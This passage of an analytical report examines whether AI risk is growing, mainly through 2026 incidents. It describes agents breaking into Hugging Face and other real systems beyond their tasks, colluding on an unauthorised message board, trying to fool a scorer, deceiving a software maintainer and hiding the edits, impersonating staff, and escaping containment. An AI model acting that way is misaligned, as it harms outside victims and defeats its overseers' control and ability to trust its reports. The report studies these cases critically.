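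They also acknowledge that their agents need a test to work towards, so the method does not help with faults that nobody has noticed. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some dangerous faults may appear only when a model works by itself for days, and each attempt to fix one would take much longer than half an hour. Alignment could then improve more slowly than ability, even if it kept improving.

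A good result on an existing test can also be misleading. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good training data, the "toxic persona" feature became more active with as little as 5 per cent bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Examining a model's internal features may therefore reveal a problem before its answers do. A model may also behave differently when it identifies a situation as a test. In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 7 per cent of those where it stated that it was a test. Some of the later scores of zero might reflect better recognition of a famous test, though the improvements on unfamiliar scenarios suggest that this is not the whole explanation.

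Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model never blackmails anyone in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 cases in a million similar situations. That estimate assumes the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful for a model that acts in many situations its testers did not imagine. Anthropic says its audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

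## Do the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 show that a destructive period has begun?

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 do not show that a destructive period has begun. AI agents, models that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, broke into real computer systems without anyone asking them to, and one tried to deceive a real person. But these were intrusions that did little known damage, and most of the agents seem to have been trying to pass a test. Some newer models keep trying where older ones gave up, which is more worrying.

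The incidents would mark the start of the period that the necessary-stage claim predicts only if they did serious harm, the harm came from the systems' own aims, and it grew as the systems became more capable. The best-known cases of 2025 fall well short of this. In July, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. The deletion looked like a mistake, and he recovered the data. In November, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude carried out most of the attack, but people chose the targets, so it is stronger evidence about their aims than about Claude's.

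### The break-in at Hugging Face

The 2026 cases are harder to dismiss because no human chose the victims. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Over several days, hundreds of the agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

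OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records: Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

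The trouble began because some of the tasks were impossible. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the permitted flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon found one that produced the right answer for any task. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they spent most of the following days trying to fool it. Greenblatt (2026) calls the Hugging Face attack an offshoot of that effort, since the agents were looking there for clues about how the scorer worked.

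Wijk and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several motives. Ninety-seven were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, 89 for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 for passwords or shared computing infrastructure, while 21 aimed to help other agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's own investigators put more weight on the search for solutions, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test.

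They also recognized that they were breaking the rules. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed some restraint. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, a second agent vetoed the idea because it would manipulate a real person. But the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, and at most six that considered it.

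These findings have serious limits, and the counts of motives are rough. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although other copies had taken part in the attack. They say they cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them. They could not question the research model, and they did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

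### Other tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

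The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share the fictional target's name, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but dismissed the concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was simulated. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

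Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic is judging its own product, and its assessment seems generous to Opus 4.7, which had noticed the mistake. It concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to "fall short of ideal behavior". Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that in September the company found a fourth case of unauthorised access.

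*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes another case, from late July. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into free software that the public uses. It researched the software's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considers this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

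AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, so the agent had not escaped from anything. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters and had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone. AISI cannot say how far the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real.

Models from other companies have behaved in similar ways. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at the three companies involved the same testing supplier, Irregular. The latest case took place in October 2026 at the research company Trajectory Labs, which says its agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The company asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them repeatedly never to give up. A Russian account, andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный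 сайт* (2026), says that about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation that runs the mathematics test. Some impersonated staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and went back to the real one. Epoch AI also set up a channel through which the agents could write to its employees. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages and tried more than 200 times to reach the test's records.

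### How much harm did they do?

The intrusions would have been crimes if people had committed them, but the damage so far is modest. Hugging Face says that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets whose names suggested a link to hacking tests. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that went beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal websites. One group reposted public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. None of these cases appears to have exposed non-public information.

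The published investigations do not report that anyone was physically hurt. California, which sued OpenAI in November 2026, had good reason to mention any injury. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. But the lawsuit cites attacks on power grids, emergency infrastructure and hospitals as potential concerns. Its claims are unproven, and losing control of an agent does not mean that the agent successfully attacked anyone.

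AI has been involved in deaths in other ways. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after failing to identify her correctly. Since 2025 several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with ChatGPT contributed to a relative's suicide. Neither is a case of a machine deciding to use violence. The crash was unintentional, and the families mainly accuse OpenAI of selling an unsafe product, though their lawsuits may show that a model's conduct can be deadly.

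An intrusion can still lead to physical harm. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, which Britain and the United States blamed on North Korea, disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and forced some to turn patients away. An agent searching for clues about a test could accidentally do the same if it damaged the wrong computer. This has not happened yet partly because of luck. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert human.

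### Hostility, zeal or bad tests?

People have explained the incidents in roughly four ways, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What should reduce the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The systems are becoming hostile | Damage that does not help with the task, hiding from people, resistance to being stopped | Changing what the systems value |
| The systems pursue tasks too eagerly | Rule-breaking where it might help with the task, and little elsewhere | Training them to respect limits and admit failure |
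| The tests were faulty | Trouble in impossible or misdescribed tests, and little elsewhere | Better tests |
| There are more agents, and people look harder | More reports, but no rise in the rate per run | Fewer agents, or a lower rate for each |

Hostility is the explanation that fits these incidents worst. The agents had deep access to Hugging Face's systems, but the investigators do not describe any agent trying to wreck them. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, one guessed that the service was overloaded with traffic and decided to wait for it to recover. The AISI agent did hide things from a human, but only to get its code approved.

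Excessive zeal explains much more. AISI concludes that its agent was trying to complete its assigned task and that the deception was a by-product. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have wanted. It resembles the reward hacking that researchers have studied in training, except that the cheating in these incidents had real victims.

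The agents at Hugging Face also helped each other in ways that nobody had assigned, so zeal for the assigned task does not explain everything they did. Many damaged their own chances in order to gather information for the others. Some agreed to experiments that would probably end their own run, and one hesitated but decided that fairness required it to go ahead. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". A researcher told the investigators that the models had in some cases been trained to collaborate with other agents, which may be why they helped each other.

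This loyalty to other agents is the closest thing in the record to an aim of the systems' own. It is not hostility towards people, but agents that take their problems to each other and never to their supervisors would be hard to control whether or not they were hostile. The same episode gives mixed evidence on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Two thirds of the agents in the sample sought passwords or infrastructure of general use, as the thesis predicts. But their willingness to end their own runs shows that a capable agent need not put its own survival first, though an agent with an impossible task had little to lose.

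Faulty tests clearly contributed. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, Anthropic gave its models false information, and Trajectory Labs made its task impossible on purpose. In a number of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But AISI adds that in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Faulty tests also don't explain why the agents responded as they did. Employees often face impossible targets and mistaken instructions, and most complain to their manager rather than break into another company. A bad test can reveal a dangerous disposition that was already there, and in that case better tests would only hide it until somebody gave the agent a badly designed job.

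Zeal can also be dangerous. Omohundro imagined a chess robot that would break into other computers without any hatred, and the agents of 2026 did something very similar to pass an exam. One of the three investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". The incidents are therefore some evidence for the mechanism behind the pessimists' forecasts, but poor evidence that the forecast catastrophe has started.

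### Are the incidents growing with capability?

The number of reports has grown. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that AI companies and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. According to The Decoder, METR had by then documented 44 in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. California's figure for OpenAI alone is more than 80, of which the company had made 27 public. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These figures measure different things, so arranging them by date would not show a trend.

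Reports also arrive in bursts, because companies search harder after a scandal. Anthropic's earliest cases date from April 2026, but it found them in July, when it went looking, and the two victims it had reached had noticed nothing. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed. The sudden rise in reported incidents in the summer of 2026 may therefore be partly due to increased attention.

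Anthropic's review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, ten million similar runs would produce about 425 break-ins. If companies ran ten times as many agents and halved the rate, there would be five times as many break-ins, even though each agent would be less likely to cause one. The total matters to the victims, but a rise in the rate would be better evidence that the machines had changed.

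AISI's exercise allows a comparison between models under similar conditions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The difference between Mythos 5 and the rest is too large for the number of agents to explain. But it may overstate how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour on its own, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity.

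In a post about the safety of a newer model built for long tasks, OpenAI says that the model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. It sometimes looked for ways to act outside the environment OpenAI had confined it to. This persistence also makes the model useful, since a model that gives up at the first obstacle cannot finish a long project. Developers have to teach it which obstacles it may work around and which restrictions it must obey, which is harder than making it less persistent.

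More successful attacks by newer models would not by themselves show that the models had become more willing to attack, because success also depends on skill. Suppose an older and a newer model each try an unauthorised attack in 30 per cent of runs. If the older model succeeds in one in five attempts and the newer one in every attempt, the older completes an attack in 6 per cent of runs and the newer in 30 per cent. The newer model would do more harm to victims because it is more skilled, even though it is no more willing to attack.

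Of the three models in the Anthropic cases, only the newest stopped on realising that its target was real, which suggests that newer models may be more careful. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing much from this, since there were only three models and they faced different situations. Mythos 5, though newer than Opus 4.7, also behaved worse than any other model in AISI's exercise. Judgement seems to vary from one model to the next rather than rising or falling steadily with ability, as one would expect if it depended on how developers had trained each model.

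If a developer finds that a model does not stay within limits, it can withhold the model, which protects the public from it in everyday use. Withholding a model gives less protection against incidents like those of 2026, because a research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the one at Hugging Face.

Better containment would help but has not yet solved the problem. On 20 September, after OpenAI strengthened its security, another research model got out of its restricted environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. California's complaint says that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the training run continued for two more hours before a person stopped it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after closing further weaknesses that its own agents had found. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research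 reported that a review earlier in the year had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

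## Will people turn to violence over AI, or need a disaster before they take precautions?

A few people have already used violence over AI, but their attacks have been small and scattered, and a war over the technology is avoidable. People have sometimes taken precautions after a warning alone, without waiting for a disaster, usually when the precautions were affordable and somebody could enforce them. Both conditions are harder to meet for AI.

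### A war over whether to build the machines

De Garis expects his war to grow out of a consumer industry. In his account, household robots and artificial brains improve every year until the industry that makes them is the world's largest. As robots approach human intelligence, people form political parties over whether to limit it. "Cosmists" want to build godlike machines, which he calls artilects, and feel almost religious about it. "Terrans" want to stop them, because an artilect might see people as pests. "Cyborgs" want to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains. Terrans then assassinate the heads of companies that build artificial brains and burn robot factories. They seize the world government that de Garis thinks will probably exist by mid-century, and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs. But the Cosmists have armed themselves in anticipation, and the war begins.

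The Terrans strike first because people could not defeat artilects once they exist, so anyone who wants to stop them must act while the builders are still human. De Garis thinks the Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the lives of billions. The conflict is a commitment problem between two groups of people, since the Cosmists cannot credibly promise that what they build will stay harmless.

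The argument assumes that the Terrans can't stop the builders with less violence. But in de Garis's story, they control a world government before the purge begins. That government could ban the work, close the factories that make advanced chips and inspect large data centres. It would need force only against people who refused to comply.

De Garis's prediction of war also depends on the machines arriving neither too quickly nor too slowly. If they arrive very quickly, they will exist before the Terrans, who oppose building them, have organised. If they arrive slowly, people may gradually merge with them, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects, and there may be few pure Terrans left to fight. De Garis replies that seeing cyborgs in daily life would alarm the Terrans and make them attack sooner.

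De Garis's evidence for a bitter split is a vote he holds at the end of his talks. He asks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe us out, and the audience usually divides between 60/40 and 40/60. But people who attend a talk about godlike machines are not a random sample of humanity. He also says that most of them, like him, feel torn, and people who feel torn are the most likely to accept a compromise.

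He gets the figure of billions dead by extending a graph of deaths in major wars, from 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to between 50 and 100 million in the Second World War. If deaths grew at a constant rate from 1815 to 1945 and kept growing at that rate, a major war in 2090 would kill about 4 billion people on the lower estimate. On the higher estimate it would kill 17 billion, far more than demographers expect to be alive. The graph also covers only how many people a major war would kill, so it isn't evidence that one will happen.

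### The Luddites

Simon thinks that if people rose against the machines, they would lose, as the Luddites did. The Luddite rising began in Nottinghamshire in 1811, when knitters broke the frames of employers who cut pay or used untrained workers to make shoddy stockings. The knitting frame was by then more than two centuries old, so the knitters were objecting to how employers used it, not to a new invention. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked machines that did threaten to replace them, and in Lancashire, crowds attacked mills with power looms.

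The government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. At Middleton, near Manchester, mill guards and then soldiers shot several people dead. Luddites in Yorkshire murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, and the movement soon faded.

The Luddites had few peaceful alternatives. Cloth workers had petitioned Parliament to enforce old laws that protected their trade, and in 1809 Parliament repealed those laws instead. Trade unions were illegal, and hardly any of the workers could vote. In democracies today, people who dislike AI can vote, strike, sue and object to planning applications, so the parallel is weaker there than Simon suggests.

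Breaking machines has sometimes delayed their use. In 1830, farm labourers in southern England destroyed hundreds of the threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. The government punished them severely, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found in *Captain Swing* (1969) that many farmers were slow to bring the machines back.

Simon gives two more reasons to doubt that a general uprising would happen or succeed. He argues first that technology will make most people better off, and that comfortable people seldom rebel. He concedes that severe shortages of food or resources could turn people's anger against the machines. The mass unemployment that Goertzel forecasts in poor countries would have a similar effect. Simon's second reason is that destroying computers achieves little, because their owners can reload everything from a backup. This argument is weaker now,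 because a backup of a large model is useless without a data centre to run it in, and a large data centre costs billions of dollars and takes a long time to replace.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, RANE's *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025) found only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure, but predicted more violence in the coming years. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes an arson attack that November on the building site of an AI data centre in Meudon, near Paris. In January 2026, an anarchist network called Vulkangruppe claimed an attack on power cables in Berlin that cut off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The group cited AI data centres' electricity use as one of its reasons.

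Some attacks have targeted people. On 6 April somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Four days later a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) says he was carrying a list of AI leaders to kill and a description of AI's threat to humanity. Two days later, someone fired a shot from a car near the house. Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* (2026) calls this a second attack, but police booked the two suspects for negligent discharge of a gun. *Gewalt gegen Persönlichkeiten der KI-Branche*, a report by the Swiss news site cash.ch, says it is unclear whether they were aiming at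 Altman. No one was injured in any of these incidents.

In June an explosion damaged an electricity substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies data centres. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) puts the damage at $150,000. Prosecutors accuse a 23-year-old man of causing the explosion while trying to attach a bomb, and his trial is due in March 2027. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* reports that he was severely burned and was the only person hurt. Neither outlet gives a motive, so it may be wrong to count this as an attack on AI.

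These events somewhat resemble the stage in de Garis's story when people attack executives and factories. But similar attacks have happened before without leading to a war. In the United States, Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1996 in a campaign against modern technology, and an extremist group killed a nanotechnology researcher in Mexico in 2011. Lubrano finds some coordination among the recent attackers but no international campaign, and he notes that such attacks rarely cause casualties. Nobody can measure the trend properly, because no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* also cautions that the Indianapolis and San Francisco cases do not amount to a unified movement.

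The attackers' motives also differ too much to fit de Garis's two camps. Vulkangruppe talks about fossil fuels, the Meudon attackers about surveillance and the war in Gaza, and the man accused of attacking Altman's home about human extinction. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that most opponents of data centres are peaceful and object to the effects on their communities and the environment. Unlike a Terran, somebody angry about water or electricity bills might be satisfied by a smaller data centre or a lower bill.

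The violence could still grow. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence, argues in *Beyond Misuse* (2026) that AI is changing work, institutions and personal relationships quickly enough to create conditions for violence. He also describes an "accountability gap", in which job applicants rejected by an algorithm, for example, may not know whom to blame and so may target a visible person or building. He expects attackers to choose less protected targets as executives hire guards. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, finds that activists are already running abusive campaigns against local officials.

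The authorities' response will matter, as it did in 1812. Abrams reports that American law enforcement has begun monitoring local opposition to data centres as a possible security threat. She and Lubrano both warn against treating lawful critics as extremists, and Lubrano thinks repressing their concerns could push some of them towards violence. Campaigners can also discourage violence. The suspect in the Altman case had asked in the protest group Stop AI's online chat whether he could discuss violence. The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads* reports that the moderators told him he would be banned for it, and he did not return.

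### War between states

States could do far more damage than lone attackers. De Garis expects military rivalry to keep the Cosmists' work going, since neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry could risk letting the other get ahead in intelligent weapons. The same rivalry could lead a state to attack its rival before the rival's machines are ready.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that a state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would try to sabotage the project. It might begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. They think the threat of sabotage would deter states from racing for a monopoly on superintelligence. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

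The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one respect, because a nuclear attack is obvious, whereas outsiders would find it hard to tell how close a training run was to superintelligence. A state might therefore attack over a false alarm or miss a real threat. It might also destroy a data centre and find that its rival had copied the model elsewhere.

States have made different choices in comparable situations. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964 but decided against it, and the two countries have lived with each other's weapons for more than 60 years. A leader has reason to attack only if the rival's project looks decisive and close to success, and if a strike would stop it. Inspections or limits on training could make these conditions less likely, so this war is avoidable too.

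### The case for learning from disaster

The other version of the claim requires only that people ignore warnings until something terrible happens. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has repeated a private remark by the head of a leading AI company, whom he does not name. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes him as saying that this executive thought the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would get governments to regulate. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* gives the rest of the reasoning, which is that without such a disaster, governments would stay out and a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe would follow.

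This is one person's political guess, reported second-hand, and that person's own company could be more careful without waiting for a government. Russell explains that a chief executive who stopped alone would lose investors and then the job, while competitors carried on. He says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both want to stop but will only if everyone else does.

Russell wants governments to set acceptable levels of risk now. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling their failure to restrain AI companies "a total dereliction of duty", which would make little sense if he thought governments could not act before a disaster. Gardels, who hopes Russell is wrong that "only a disaster can save us", therefore overstates Russell's view.

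Safety rules often follow accidents. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created a new agency to control American airspace. By one estimate, the industry has since learned enough to cut a passenger's risk of dying on a flight from about 1 in 350,000 around 1970 to 1 in 13.7 million around 2020.

But aviation also learns from accidents that nearly happen. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after the pilots misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning, which could have prevented the crash, had not reached TWA's. The crash led NASA to begin running a confidential system in 1976 through which crews from any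 airline could report near misses.

The history of nuclear power supports the executive even less. A reactor of the Chernobyl type partly melted near Leningrad in 1975. In 1983, tests at a plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers did not fix the fault before the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and the operators there did not know how dangerous it was. The smaller accident had not led the Soviets to prevent the larger one, so harm alone does not ensure that people learn from it. After Chernobyl, reactor operators around the world founded an association to share lessons and inspect each other's plants, but three reactors still melted down at Fukushima in 2011.

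The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that such failures arise in systems where small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw (complexity) and their effects spread before anyone can intervene (tight coupling). At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

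A system of hundreds of AI agents passing messages to each other at high speed is complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow's theory is a reason to expect accidents, though not to expect that they will stop. Perrow thought that safety devices could themselves cause accidents by making a system more complex. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because he did not think people could learn to run them safely enough to justify the risk.

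### Precautions that came first

In 1974 biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, although nobody had fallen ill. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the advice into rules for the research it funded, and it later relaxed them as the danger proved smaller than feared.

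This pause was relatively easy to arrange. The field was small, few companies had money at stake, and researchers who broke the rules could lose their public funding. The scientists also feared that politicians would impose stricter limits if they didn't act.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that precaution can work for a large industry too, without a disaster to prompt it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments began negotiating before British scientists reported an alarming hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. They signed the treaty before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole, and long before anyone could have counted the resulting skin cancers.

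Again, the circumstances helped. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer countries comply.

AI has some of these advantages. Few companies can train the most capable models, and they depend on a small number of chip makers. But a company that gives up a more capable model has no equally profitable substitute, and AI has no agreed measurement comparable to the ozone readings for CFCs. The sums of money are also enormous. In his January essay, summarised in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei argues that AI is so valuable that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain it at all, a problem he calls "the trap".

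Even so, some governments have acted without a disaster like Chernobyl. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California passed a law in September 2025 that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both laws came before the break-ins of 2026, though they mostly require companies to assess and disclose risks and do not limit how capable a model can be.

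### When nobody can learn from the accident

Learning from accidents works in aviation because a crash leaves almost everyone in the world alive. Investigators recover the flight recorders and find the cause, and regulators change the rules before most other aircraft meet the same problem. People could not learn anything useful from an accident that killed everyone or left a hostile machine permanently in control.

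Suppose people need five serious accidents to learn how to handle a technology safely, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being irreversible. They have a 95 per cent chance of surviving all five. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being irreversible, this falls to 59 per cent. If the technology grows more powerful between accidents, so that the chances are 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent, people have a 66 per cent chance of surviving, and the last two accidents account for most of the danger. A society that has to learn from accidents should therefore learn as much as possible from the small early ones, when the risk of irreversible harm is still low.

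AI also differs from aircraft in that millions of copies of a model can run at once. If they respond in the same way to the same event, there may be no second chance to correct them. Two planes of the same model may share a fault, but they usually meet the conditions that expose it at different times.

People can study some dangers without experiencing them. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the American bomb project worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They could not test this, so they calculated how quickly the reaction would lose heat and concluded that it could not sustain itself. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for a superintelligence. That is a reason to delay building one, because otherwise people would learn about the danger through an accident.

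### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The break-ins of 2026 test the executive's prediction, because they frightened people without killing anyone. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). After another model escaped on 20 September, OpenAI paused training again. Reuters reported that month, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the company had also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits.

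Companies lose money by delaying their best products, so these pauses are better evidence of a change than statements would be. The pauses contradict the strictest version of the disaster argument, that only mass death changes what people do. But each training pause lasted only weeks, and the first did not prevent the September escape. Detection may have improved, since OpenAI apparently noticed the September escape much sooner than the July attack.

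On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. This fits Russell's account, because Anthropic and OpenAI accepted a measure that would not put them far behind their rivals and left the slowdown to an agreement that they do not yet have.

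On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Asilomar recommendations were also voluntary at first, but the government soon required researchers to follow them to get funding. The AI accord has no such penalty, and on the day of the signing President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

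The lessons have also spread slowly. Trajectory Labs set its agents their impossible task in October, three months after impossible tasks had led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Unlike the TWA pilots, the company could have read about the earlier case in the news. But California sued OpenAI in November without waiting for deaths. If the state wins, the court could impose penalties that the White House accord lacks.
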